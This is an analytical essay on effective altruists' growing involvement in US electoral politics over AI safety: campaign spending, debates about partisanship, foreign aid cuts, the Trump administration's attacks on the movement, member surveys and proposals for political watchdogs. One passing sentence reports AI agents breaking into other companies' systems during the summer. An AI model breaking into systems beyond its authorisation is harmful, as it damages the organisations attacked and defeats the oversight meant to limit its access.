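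Public anger about AI may have contributed to the wave. In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Shor found that AI ranked only 22nd among voters' concerns, but the two findings may be compatible, because a ranking makes people choose between issues, whereas they can call many things a major factor if a pollster asks about each. The exit poll question also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity bills. Neither result shows that fear of extinction won any votes.

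To measure the effect of campaign money, a network could list pairs of similar candidates in similar races, toss a coin to decide which of each pair to support, and compare the results. If money raised a candidate's probability of winning from 50% to 60%, researchers would need nearly 800 races to have a good chance of detecting the difference from wins and losses alone, and the House has only 435 seats. Comparing vote shares would take fewer races, because it would also count gains that don't change the result, such as three extra points for a candidate who still loses. Mailed leaflets would be easier to study, because a campaign can send them to randomly chosen streets within a single district.

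None of this would measure how much Leading the Future frightened politicians, which was its main effect. A few days after its first advertisements against Bores, Governor Hochul was considering a weaker version of the RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*, and the law she signed in December differed from the bill the legislature had passed. The advertisements may have influenced her, but technology companies had lobbied against the bill long before they appeared. A better test would compare legislators who faced a serious primary challenge in 2026 with those who did not, to see whether the first group became less willing to sponsor AI safety bills after November 2025, when the attacks on Bores began.

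## What does neutrality between the parties cost, and what does giving it up cost?

Public First ran one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans, so even the biggest spenders on AI safety tried not to choose a party. Most EA organisations are more cautious and say nothing about candidates. Some members began to question this caution in 2025, when the Trump administration cut most US foreign aid programmes, which few people in the movement had prepared for.

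### What members don't say in public

"Politics is an EA blindspot", the August 2025 Forum post by a member called LintzA, was originally titled "Nonpartisanship is also the mindkiller, albeit a useful one". LintzA argued that a few politicians probably have more influence than anyone else over how governments handle AI, and that the same is true of most other EA causes. Many prominent members think politics may be a top priority, but they discuss it in private.

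LintzA believes this self-censorship leads people who read only the public discussion to take politics less seriously than they should. It also leads researchers to neglect questions that depend on who holds power, and the movement to plan with a poor understanding of the US government, which probably matters more to its causes than any other institution. A think tank might spend a year designing a federal agency to license AI models without asking whether the president would sign the law or appoint competent people to run the agency. Someone would have to write frankly about a particular president to answer that.

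LintzA thinks most members of the movement should stay nonpartisan, and asks only that they recognise the drawbacks and find ways for somebody to do the political analysis. LintzA also points out that the legal obstacle to supporting candidates is smaller than many members think. A charity can't support them, but the same people can run a separate 501(c)(4), as the conservative activist Charlie Kirk did.

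One reader suggested that members could be openly partisan if both parties' supporters posted equally often. In a movement split 80% to 20%, each member of the minority would have to post four times as often as each member of the majority. Survey respondents are split more unevenly, with about 70% on the left or centre-left and 4.5% on the right, so each right-wing member would have to write about sixteen times as much as each member on the left. Another participant thought it more practical for members to make clear that they were speaking for themselves and not for EA or AI safety.

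The movement may also do more political work than outsiders can see. Some members believe that people who enter politics for EA reasons avoid mentioning EA because many voters and officials dislike the name. If so, the movement has more political knowledge than appears on the Forum, but a new researcher has no way to find it.

### Foreign aid as a test

In September 2024, two months before the presidential election, LintzA spent an hour or two estimating how the result would affect foreign aid. If Kamala Harris matched Joe Biden's aid spending and Donald Trump returned to his first-term level, a Harris victory would mean about $16 billion more in aid over four years.

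Trump won and cut much more than that estimate assumed. By March 2025 his administration had cancelled 83% of the programmes of USAID, the main US aid agency. A study in the medical journal *The Lancet* that July linked USAID's funding to about 92 million fewer deaths between 2001 and 2021, and projected about 14 million additional deaths by 2030 if the cuts continued. Both figures come from a statistical model, and the projection had an uncertainty range of about 8 million to 20 million. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Singer (2026) cites GiveWell's estimate that donations to the charities it recommends will save over 340,000 lives. Even a tenth of the projected 14 million deaths would be about four times that number.

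Some members replied that the movement could not have prevented this. The Harris campaign had already raised around $2 billion, voters did not want to send more money abroad, and several effective altruists preferred Trump. An open effort to defeat Trump would also have angered him, and he went on to win.

This is probably right about the result, but it doesn't settle whether trying was worthwhile. Harris would have become president if she had won Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania, where Trump led by a total of about 230,000 votes. At $1,000 a vote, making up that deficit would have cost $230 million, and probably more, because those states were already full of advertising. Nobody knew the margin in advance, so a donor in September 2024 had to consider the chance that one more vote would decide the election. If that chance was 1 in 10 million in a close state, a vote there was worth $1,600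 of foreign aid on average. That is $1.60 of aid per dollar donated if a vote costs $1,000, and $16 if it costs $100. Since the average dollar of government aid does less good than a dollar to the best charities, a return of $1.60 is unimpressive, though $16 is respectable.

The movement had options other than trying to change the election result. One reader asked whether preventing the cuts would have taken politics at all, rather than friendship with Elon Musk, who led the cost-cutting effort. LintzA suggested that charities could have planned for large cuts. The cuts overwhelmed aid organisations, and a plan might have kept more of PEPFAR, the US programme against HIV, running. Planning would have cost little compared with an election campaign. But someone would have had to write before the vote that a particular candidate was likely to cut aid, which the movement's habits discouraged.

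Events in Congress, however, support neutrality. In July 2025 Congress cancelled about $8 billion of aid it had already approved, by 51 votes to 48 in the Senate and 216 to 213 in the House. Before the Senate voted, Republican senators got a further $400 million cut to PEPFAR removed from the bill. The votes were close enough for a few Republicans to decide the outcome, and they were more likely to listen to aid groups that had not spent the previous year campaigning against their party.

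### A partisan donor and a neutral foundation

Dustin Moskovitz, the movement's largest funder, was never neutral in his private giving. He pledged $20 million in 2016 to help defeat Trump, and he was among the ten largest donors in the 2024 elections, again on the Democratic side. These gifts were separate from Coefficient Giving's grants, but a Republican who looks up who funds AI safety research will find a major Democratic donor.

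The movement therefore already suffered some of the harms of partisanship while its ordinary members avoided politics. Some members also doubt that more money would have helped, because Moskovitz gave tens of millions of dollars and his candidate still lost.

### Should effective altruists defend American democracy?

Since Trump's return to office, some members have proposed making the defence of US democracy a cause in its own right. They argue that the end of US democracy would set back global health, animal welfare and AI safety by more than the movement could advance them by working within those fields. The danger would be greatest if a president who wanted to stay in power controlled very advanced AI.

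One Forum member called stopping Trump the most important task in the world and said that nobody could coherently be both an effective altruist and a Trump supporter. Making opposition to Trump a test of who counts as an effective altruist would be a mistake, because members judge politicians by their likely effects, and people who share a goal can disagree about those. It would also confirm what the movement's opponents say about it.

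Critics of the proposal think the cause is important but neither neglected nor tractable. Lawyers, journalists and donors already spend huge sums on it, and effective altruists have no obvious talent for politics. One critic cited the failed attempt by OpenAI's board to remove Sam Altman in 2023, and recommended finding and funding people who are good at politics. Another doubted that a movement of mostly white, highly educated and socially liberal people would understand why so many Latino voters had turned to Trump.

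Others answered that political campaigns have enough charming people but need some who will tell them what the polls show. One member wanted the movement to use its personal connections instead, by urging Anthropic's leaders to break with Palantir, a company that sells software to the military. A sceptic replied that Amodei probably does not feel answerable to effective altruists and would be unlikely to act against Anthropic's interests to please them.

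Some work to protect democracy doesn't require choosing a party. In 2022, members of both parties voted for the Electoral Count Reform Act, which made it harder for Congress or the vice-president to overturn a presidential election. Such measures can protect an election whichever side tries to overturn it, and a nonpartisan organisation can support them without losing its Republican contacts. A donor who believes only one party threatens democracy may still find them too weak.

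### The argument from climate change

The main reason for neutrality is that AI laws will need votes from both parties. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Trump, who opposes slowing AI down, can veto bills until January 2029. Anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years can't simply wait for a friendlier government.

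*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay, begins with an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress, founds an institute and appears on television, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform. Her audience starts to wonder whether the asteroid is real. The essayist accepts that AI safety is political, since its supporters want governments to regulate rich companies and sign treaties. The essayist argues that campaigners should take part in the politics needed to achieve those goals, but keep their views on housing, immigration and the Middle East out of their public work.

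The essayist cites the history of climate change as evidence. Protecting the planet for our children ought to appeal to everyone, but the solutions threatened powerful industries, which spent decades and billions of dollars presenting climate action as a left-wing cause. Solutions such as regulation and international agreements also resembled what the left already wanted. Activists then made matters worse by taking up many other left-wing causes, which convinced sceptical Republicans that they were being asked to accept them all as a package. The essayist recommends that AI safety organisations endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI safety, and look for champions in both parties. The essayist also argues that the more public a person's role, the more they should keep their opinions on other issues to themselves.

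The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula offer a different explanation of how Americans became divided over climate change. They compared decades of news coverage with opinion polls and found that, as the issue became more prominent, reports increasingly quoted politicians, more often Democrats than Republicans. Organised climate sceptics got less space in the mainstream news than their reputation suggests. Republican voters tended to become more sceptical after Democratic politicians' messages became more common, which suggests that they were reacting against the other party as well as following their own. The study relies largely on which trend came first, so something else may have driven both.

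If Merkley and Stecula are right, activists' opinions on housing probably matter less than the essayist thinks. An AI safety researcher can keep silent about every other subject and still see Republicans turn away because Democratic politicians have taken up her cause. Merkley and Stecula's findings support the advice to find champions in both parties, and also suggest that Republican voters should hear about AI risk from Republicans. Campaigners can only partly influence which politicians take up their cause, since they can't stop a Democrat from agreeing with them in public.

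One reader, disputing the essay from the left, argued that safety-minded people's dislike of the left had led many of them to take jobs at AI companies, where they helped to start a race. The reader thought they would have been warier of the companies' commercial motives if they had joined the left. The essayist replied that many people on the left think AI is a scam that doesn't work, so they reject the basic premise of AI safety. Another reader pointed out that almost half the potential voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, support action on climate change. This suggests that voters can be less divided than their politicians, and that the link between a cause and a party varies between countries.

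### What voters of each party think about AI

American voters had not divided over AI regulation by autumn 2026, although they had begun to divide over some related questions. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) both report a national poll that offered respondents the choices "too fast", "about right" and "too slow". The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) surveyed 1,000 likely voters in Georgia between 7 and 15 October.

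| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (US) | about 75% | about 50% |
| The government should do more to regulate AI (Georgia) | 82% | 61% |
| Opposes building more data centres (Georgia) | 79% | 47% |

In Georgia, majorities in both parties wanted more regulation of AI, a month after the president began calling fears about it a hoax. Nationally, most Democrats and most Republicans thought it was important for the government to keep AI under human control. Few Americans yet thought that either party would handle AI better than the other.

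Opinion on climate change once looked similar. In the late 1990s, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans. The 25-point gap over the speed of AI is not much smaller than that 2008 gap, though the questions are too different for a close comparison. Pollsters would have to repeat one question for years to see whether opinion on AI is following the same path.

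Georgia's parties were further apart on data centres (32 points) than on regulation (21 points). Opponents of data centres worried mainly about the environment, local quality of life, and the use of water and electricity. A safety group that joined their campaigns would gain many supporters but also tie itself to the more partisan issue.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

In September 2026 the Trump administration made effective altruism a target. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with his public warning on 8 September, and four days later Dario Amodei called for slower AI development. The following Monday, Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that "the whole thing is a hoax", Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks, a venture capitalist and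 Trump's former chief AI adviser, accused groups with EA ties of belonging to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher rules. By 17 September officials were running an organised campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy, according to Gold (2026) in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*.

A memo circulated in the White House the next week. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, obtained a copy and reported that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work there, so the common description "White House memo" is slightly inaccurate. The adviser wrote that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and accused it of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The adviser also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", and named Amodei and his sister Daniela among the people who had built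 the EA network.

The accusations exaggerate ideas that some effective altruists hold. Many value a foreigner's life as much as a fellow citizen's, and some work to reduce the suffering of farmed shrimp. In *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, the right-wing researcher DataRepublican cites calculations by Rethink Priorities that weigh 32 shrimp against one human, but acknowledges that the researchers did not present the figures as ratios of absolute worth.

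Conservative outlets took up the theme. The New York Post called the movement a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller wrote of an "AI Doomsday Cartel", Khaleej Times reported. Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?* stressed that effective altruists overwhelmingly vote for Democrats. Staying neutral gives organisations no defence against this last charge, because it is largely true of their members.

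But the movement also has enemies on the left and in business, so effective altruists who gave up neutrality to join the Democrats could not be sure of a welcome. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) described the movement as Silicon Valley's justification for hoarding wealth. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that its beliefs were crazy and dangerous. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism.

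### How the movement answered

EA organisations responded mostly by explaining themselves. In an AFP story that Khaleej Times published, Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism said that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". He saw the attention as a chance to open up, and cited good attendance at the movement's October conference in New York. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thought it good that the movement has no leader, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

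Having no leader also makes it hard for the movement to prove that it is neutral. No spokesperson can disown a member who says that all effective altruists must oppose Trump, or promise a Republican senator that members will keep their other opinions to themselves. The Amodeis have dealt with the problem by distancing themselves from the movement. Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruist", but the memo named her anyway.

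Peter Singer was more combative. He wrote in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that he at first took the Defense Department's slogan for satire. In October, Singer contrasted Trump's unpopularity with effective altruism's majority support among people who know its ideas, and linked the attacks to the administration's cuts to foreign aid. That link may persuade readers who already dislike Trump, but a Republican who might have supported malaria nets now also has to agree with an attack on his president.

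The attacks did not seem to reassure the public about AI. In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Forlini also thought that hostility to AI had grown since the attacks began. But AI agents had also been breaking into other companies' systems that summer, which would have worried people whatever the president said about effective altruism.

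### Would the attacks have come anyway?

If campaigning caused the backlash, those who warned against it were right about an important drawback. The timing gives them some support, because the attacks on EA became coordinated only after Coxon and Amodei spoke out. DataRepublican describes how the effort began on the right. Coxon's post had more than 170 million views, and prominent Democrats, AI executives and safety campaigners quoted it. Right-wing users on X then asked whether it was all a campaign, looked up who funded the organisations involved, and kept finding effective altruism. From Merkley and Stecula's work on the climate, we would expect such a reaction once Democrats promoted the message.

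But opposition to AI safety is older than these events. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, before Public First existed. In mid-October, a few days before Alex Bores entered his congressional race, Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that suited it. *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* (Smith, 2026) describes the administration's March 2026 proposals to minimize regulation and override state laws. The Defense Department had its own quarrel with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for some purposes.

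Forlini suggests that Trump and other opponents of regulation attack EA to discredit public worry about AI before it turns into law. If so, effective altruists could have avoided the attacks only by having no influence on the law, since even quiet advisers would have become targets once legislators began to follow their advice. Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an editorial first published by The Economist, also takes the attacks as a sign of the movement's influence, and adds that critics who want to speed up AI find it easier to attack effective altruists than their arguments.

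The choice of targets also suggests that staying out of elections gave little protection. The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, accused effective altruists of planning a campaign for a government slowdown. It mentioned a donation to one of Public First's super PACs, but much of its evidence concerned two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. It listed their funders, their staff's accounts on the EA Forum, and past romantic relationships. DataRepublican's account likewise begins with someone tracing METR's money.

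The Stanford Review also found that The Wall Street Journal had published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his post, and that his account was less than a week old. This shows that he arranged publicity in advance, as people who resign in protest often do, but not that effective altruist funders directed him. Shared funding is weak evidence of a plot in a field where a few donors pay for much of the work, because the same links would exist if everyone had acted independently.

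Public warnings most likely determined when the attacks came, but the prospect of regulation would probably have brought some attack eventually. Donations to Democrats made the movement an easier target, but they explain little about the timing, since Moskovitz had been making them for ten years.

Counting how often officials and conservative outlets mentioned effective altruism each week since 2024 would help to check this. Mentions should have risen after Public First began spending if election money was the main provocation, or after the open letter in July and Coxon's resignation in September if public warnings were. A rise whenever an AI law came close to passing would suggest that campaigners could have done little to prevent the attacks. Testimony from the officials who planned the campaign and earlier drafts of the memo would be even better evidence.

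Votes in Congress will be the best evidence of the separate cost to legislation. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Jay Obernolte each introduced a bill on AI. If Republicans who supported such bills before September withdraw their support, while colleagues with similar voters and donors keep backing other technology laws, the attacks on effective altruism will have done real damage to AI safety.

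## How far have attitudes changed, and among whom?

Only some effective altruists had turned to politics, though Trump's officials treated them all as a single political force, and it is hard to say how many of the others approved. Public records show who gave to candidates, but not what the donors think about politics in general. Someone may donate for the first time because a better candidate has come along, without changing their beliefs, and a person who decides that the old norm was a mistake may still never go to a protest.

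### What the surveys asked

No published survey seems to have asked effective altruists about protest, campaigning or political donations both before 2022 and since. The closest evidence comes from the EA Survey, which let respondents rate "politics" alongside poverty, AI and other causes in 2015 and 2017. In *Have EA priorities changed over time*, Hurford and Barnett (2017) matched 184 people who had answered in both years. For each cause, they counted the people who had come to see it as a top or near-top priority and subtracted those who had stopped. AI had a net gain of 29 people, while politics had a net loss of 13, the largest of any cause. The Brexit vote and Trump's first victory fell between the two surveys, so these events had not made politics a higher priority for the group overall.

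*EA Survey 2017 Series Cause Area Preferences* (McCormick, 2017) reports that many respondents thought politics should get none of the movement's resources. Politics ranked last or second to last in most cities, though not in New York or Cambridge, England. But one reader objected that politics is a means, whereas reducing poverty is an end. A member who wanted to lobby for better treatment of hens would probably have chosen animal welfare, so the low rating is weak evidence of what members thought of lobbying.

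The comparison can't be extended to the 2022 and 2024 surveys because they left politics off their lists of causes. The 2022 results are in Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization*, which had about 3,000 respondents, and the 2024 results are in Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, which had about 1,850. Both surveys included a statement about supporting "low-probability, high-impact interventions", which is relevant to political giving because such giving usually offers a small chance of a large benefit. In 2022, 66% of respondents were comfortable supporting these interventions and 19% were not. Those views had hardly changed by 2024, while AI risk had risen to share first place with global health among causes.

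LessWrong's surveys are an even weaker guide to how attitudes have changed. Only 61 people answered in 2020, according to *2022 Survey Results*, and 72% of the 2022 respondents had never taken an earlier LessWrong survey. A change between years could just mean that different people answered.

The best recent evidence comes from people who lead organisations or are influential in AI safety. In February 2026, 58 people due to attend a summit on existential risk each chose, from 14 kinds of work, up to three that they thought most needed significantly more resources. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports that advocacy was in the top group, along with policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by about nine people (15%). If everyone had picked three at random, each kind of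 work would have got 21%.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites this result to argue that an extra unit of effort now does more good through advocacy than through research. The respondents answered a question about extra resources, so they may still think research should get most of the total. "Advocacy" can also mean lobbying, and nobody asked them about elections.

Several readers criticised the choice of who was invited. One estimated that the invited circle represented only about 30% of thinking on AI safety. Another listed groups outside it, including PauseAI, MIRI, academic researchers and Anthropic's staff, but an attendee replied that about half of those groups had been decently represented. More people from PauseAI would presumably have raised the vote for advocacy, though more academics might have lowered it. A single survey can't show a change, but such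 a low vote for technical research is striking in a field that began with it.

### How Jeff Kaufman came round

Personal accounts give reasons for changes in attitude that surveys leave out. Jeff Kaufman, the effective altruist who wrote about trust between moral traders in 2014, now works at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. In *Coming Around To Political Donations*, Kaufman (2026) recalls a 2021 Forum post which argued that small donors could achieve a lot by giving to election campaigns, an argument he found weird but plausible. The appeal for donations to Carrick Flynn's campaign did not convince him at first either, but after many conversations he and his wife, Julia, made their first political donation since college.

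Kaufman concluded from Flynn's defeat that donors should find out early whether voters like a candidate, and that having won a local election is a very good sign. He remained willing to give, but for several years he saw no opportunity that seemed good enough. In autumn 2025 he met Eric Neyman, who was setting up a group to rank political donations by their effect on the long-term future. Kaufman read Neyman's estimate for Alex Bores, spoke briefly to Bores and donated. He later gave to several other candidates, most of them Democrats.

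On 6 June 2026, before Bores lost, Kaufman said he should make political donations his main form of giving. The reason he took longest to grasp was that the law lets a billionaire give a candidate no more hard money than Kaufman can, and bars most charitable money from going to candidates at all. Much of what Anthropic's employees are likely to give is in donor-advised funds, which hold money already committed to charity. Kaufman's uncommitted savings are therefore unusually useful to a candidate.

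lincolnq (2025), in *Dollars in political giving are less fungible than you might think*, had reached a similar conclusion the previous October, having once valued a dollar in such a fund about as highly as a dollar in the bank. Suppose a donor pays 30% tax on her last $10,000 of income. She can put all $10,000 into a fund, or pay the tax and keep $7,000 to give to a candidate. The political gift is better only if each dollar does at least 1.43 times as much good. A donor who thinks it does should stop filling the fund, because she can't take the money out again for a campaign.

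Kaufman already gave to a candidate in 2022. He changed his mind about which candidates can win and about what his own money can do that other people's can't, not about whether politics would ruin his judgement.

Rachel Shu wrote the 2021 post that got him interested. Three days after Bores's defeat, she commented that she had published it to prepare readers for the later appeal for Flynn, as part of what she called a "coordinated political strategy" in which she had a minor role. Her argument may still have been sound, but forum readers weighing it would want to know that a campaign had planned the post.

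Forum members gave Kaufman's post 140 points, a much warmer reception than the 2020 post about helping Democrats received. The comparison is imperfect because Kaufman gives to candidates of both parties, but it suggests that readers have become more willing to see a case for electoral giving.

### Why allies don't criticise one another

Raemon, the LessWrong moderator who retitled Yudkowsky's essay in 2021, also donated to both Flynn and Bores. In *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?* (December 2025), he explains that he felt uneasy about donating to Flynn because the case for him seemed to be mostly that he was an effective altruist. Money was plentiful then, and Raemon had heard people say that anyone could get some by claiming to care about the right causes. He felt fairly confident giving Bores $7,000 because Bores had passed the RAISE Act.

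Raemon still accepts Yudkowsky's warning. He wants a lasting group of donors and voters who can act together without losing their judgement. Its main purpose would be to stop anyone building dangerously powerful AI. He thinks winning power would not be enough, because the regulator might fill with self-serving officials, or the trusted experts might be wrong about which limits on AI training would work.

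He worries most about what he calls "mutual reputation alliances", in which people recommend one another and keep quiet about one another's faults. For example, a campaign worker might discover that her candidate has broken a private promise. If she tells donors, she embarrasses the friends who vouched for him, and they may not recommend her for her next job. If she and others like her stay quiet, donors hear only praise and can't tell whether it is deserved. The people who know a politician's character best have usually worked with him, so they are the most likely to belong to such an alliance. They may also fear revenge or a libel suit.

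Raemon expects the habit to spread from politicians to the people who raise money for them, and then to the rest of the community. It could mislead donors even if every insider judged the candidate accurately, unlike the competitive debaters who persuaded themselves.

### Watchdogs and broken promises

Raemon proposes that some people rally donors while others, whom he calls watchdogs, evaluate the candidates. Few people are good at both, and he thinks rallying a crowd often takes a frame of mind closer to the one Yudkowsky described. While a campaign was raising money quietly to avoid alerting its rivals, the watchdogs would share their findings privately. They would publish them afterwards for anyone to check. They would separate what they observed from what they inferred, and report on each cause separately so a donor who cared about AI but not veganism could ignore the rest. Some of them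 would watch the coalition for signs of decay.

He ranks the evidence about a candidate roughly as follows:

- The best evidence is that the candidate has stood by a principle at a political cost or passed a useful bill, and has no history of sociopathic behaviour.
- It is weaker evidence that the candidate has publicly promised to work on the problem, which at least lets people complain later, and usually talks sense.
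- At a minimum, the candidate should talk sense in private and seem qualified for the office. Ideally someone who has spotted impostors before would vouch for him or her.

The ranking reflects how hard each kind of evidence is to fake. Suppose that all sincere candidates and 90% of insincere ones tell donors in private that they care about AI safety. By Bayes' rule, a donor who is 50% confident that a candidate is sincere should become only 53% confident after hearing this. If 30% of sincere candidates but only 3% of insincere ones have passed a serious AI bill, learning that the candidate has passed one should instead raise the donor's confidence from 50% to 91%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why Raemon trusted Bores's record more than the people who recommended him.

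He would hold people who run political committees to a similar standard, and ask what they have done to make it hard for themselves to abandon their principles. His example is OpenAI, where he thinks control by a nonprofit board made it slow and difficult for the company to change course, though it did not prevent the change.

Raemon also suggests public prediction markets on whether politicians will keep their word. If a contract that pays $1 when a senator breaks a promise trades at 30 cents, traders think there is about a 30% chance that she will break it. A watchdog who had often forecast broken promises correctly could ask donors to trust what he had learned in private. This would work best for precise promises, such as a vote for a named bill, but one of Raemon's sample questions is whether he will think, within five years, that a candidate has betrayed a campaign promise, which leaves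 the verdict to one person. The market would have to cancel the bets if the candidate lost, since someone out of office can't break a promise about how to vote.

An earlier draft described the plan as a GiveWell for political action. Raemon dropped the comparison because it implied an organisation, and people in an organisation share a reputation. Each of them feels pressure not to say anything that might harm the others, which recreates the alliance he wants to escape. When an independent watchdog promises a source to keep a secret, the promise binds only that watchdog. He therefore prefers a loose collection of individuals and very small groups, with donors who support all of them.

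He wants LessWrong to remain a place for evaluation. Members may argue that electing a candidate would do good or harm, but he is wary of posts that gather statements of support, even for Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

### Objections to the plan

One reader doubted that politicians risk much by making a public promise, because voters rarely abandon a politician they otherwise like for breaking one. Raemon replied that a public promise only has to be harder to fake than a private assurance, and that few politicians will say on record that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Voters do sometimes punish a broken promise. Britain's Liberal Democrats pledged in 2010 to vote against higher university fees, joined a government that roughly tripled the maximum, and fell from 57 seats to 8 at the next election, though voters had other complaints about that government. But most American voters care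 less about AI than British students cared about fees, so donors would have to do most of the punishing.

Another reader asked who would watch the watchdogs, and argued that no system of checks can work without shared values. Raemon answered that readers would check the published reports, that almost anyone could become a watchdog, and that the system only had to be good enough to justify larger donations. This answer works better for the second election than for the first, because donors have to decide while the reports are still private. Shu's account of her own post came about five years after she wrote it. Donors who read a late report can't get their money back, but they can learn whom to distrust next time.

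A reader in New Zealand mentioned The Opportunities Party, a minor party there that has won little support. He thought this was because good reasoning gives voters nothing to identify with. Raemon said he did not want a new party and expected mostly to support ordinary Democrats and Republicans. A harsher critic thought campaigns for AI regulation fail because their demands are either absurd, such as stopping all research forever, or easy for others to exploit for their own ends. Watchdogs who studied only a candidate's character would miss this problem, so they would have to judge the bills as well.

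Individuals also have little money for libel lawyers. Another commenter suggested that a separate organisation hold money for their defence, and Raemon admitted that he had not thought hard about lawsuits.

### Where the main organisations stand

Large EA organisations have been more cautious than individual members. The Centre for Effective Altruism's Forum still keeps posts about candidates off its front page. 80,000 Hours advises readers on voting, and Coefficient Giving funds policy work and issue campaigns, but neither activity commits the organisation to a candidate.

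Some of their employees have nevertheless donated to candidates in their own names. Neyman took similar care with his appeal, *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*. He turned the Forum version into a link to his own site so strangers would see he was not speaking for effective altruism as a whole.

### Who is still unconvinced

Ian Turner, replying to Kaufman, agreed that small donors might have a large effect, but he stays out of political giving because he can't tell whose advice to follow. He trusts GiveWell because he has checked parts of its reasoning, but outsiders can't check political donation advice the same way because the adviser has to keep important information from opponents. Turner added that an adviser with many followers would become a target for political operatives. He knows a lobbyist who speaks to him candidly, but he still doesn't have a good sense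 of how effective the man's work is.

Kaufman answered that evaluation is hard everywhere. To judge his own job at SecureBio, he would have to estimate how likely someone is to engineer a pathogen, how much sooner his team would detect it, and how much harm the warning would prevent. For political donations, he follows the recommendations of Neyman's group. But this doesn't address Turner's point about how to choose an evaluator. Raemon's watchdogs are an attempt to solve that problem.

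A reader called ScienceMon objected that people have often believed the best thing they could do for the world was to put their own group in power. ScienceMon found it much more unusual and admirable to spend money on the world's poorest people and ask for nothing in return. Kaufman replied that he supports candidates in both parties for what they would do about AI and pandemics, and that attempts to help the poor have also gone badly.

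Anton Leicht, the commentator who warned against a broad popular coalition, objects to how donors spend the money. In *The Flood*, he argues that large sums spent too narrowly and visibly provoke opponents and invite suspicion, and could even put politicians off the whole subject. He wants many groups to give the money to candidates across the political spectrum, but he finds only a handful of AI safety advocacy organisations in Washington, and most of them have similar ideas about tactics.

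### Did members change their minds, or did AI change?

Members may have decided that they were wrong about politics in general. Or they may still hold their old objections but think AI has become so urgent and so public that those objections matter less. The first explanation implies that people who work on foreign aid or farmed animals should be turning to elections too, while the second implies that the change should be largest among those who worry about AI.

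Most of the evidence favours the second. Members' comfort with long shots barely changed between 2022 and 2024, while their concern about AI grew. Bores and Wiener, the candidates for whom Neyman made his strongest appeals, had both written AI laws. The people who put advocacy near the top in the 2026 leaders' survey also thought time was short. Their median estimates were a 50% chance that AI would be able to do more than 90% of jobs by 2033, and a 25% chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose power before 2100. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues for political work on the grounds that a catastrophe may be only a few years away and that politicians' attention may soon pass.

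Some people did learn things that apply to any cause. Kaufman's savings would be just as useful to a candidate who wanted to restore foreign aid, because of the limits on hard money, and his rule about local office would also apply.

Urgency weakens some of the old objections more than others. Few donors can or will give hard money to candidates because of their views on AI, so the argument that the field is crowded is much weaker here. The worry that politics harms reasoning remains, because a donor who thinks her candidate's defeat would bring human extinction closer has a stronger motive to hide bad news about him than a donor who wants lower taxes. Raemon's decision to design safeguards while donating is consistent with this, as he still believed that politics is dangerous to think about.

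### Is AI safety leaving effective altruism behind?

If AI explains most of the change, members who care about other causes may find little in the movement's politics that concerns them. In the 2024 survey, respondents on average wanted to give about 37% of resources to near-term human causes such as global health, 35% to causes that concern the long-term future, including AI, and 24% to animals. Highly engaged members would give 38.9% to long-term causes and 29.6% to near-term human ones, while less engaged members would give 29.7% and 45.8%. The members most likely to organise a campaign therefore have different priorities from many of the people the public will associate with it.

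Recruitment could suffer as well. In a smaller survey around the end of 2023, Elsey and Moss asked people whether they would still have joined if the movement had not been significantly engaged with the causes that interested them most at the time, and 31.5% thought they probably would not have. People who might have joined because of malaria nets may never look closely at the movement if they know it only from news about super PACs.

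Kaufman feels some of this loss himself. He found it depressing to move his money from global poverty to catastrophic risks, because it took him further from people who would clearly benefit now, and he feels the same way about political donations. Another member replied that he had not joined effective altruism for the warm feelings, but that he missed them.

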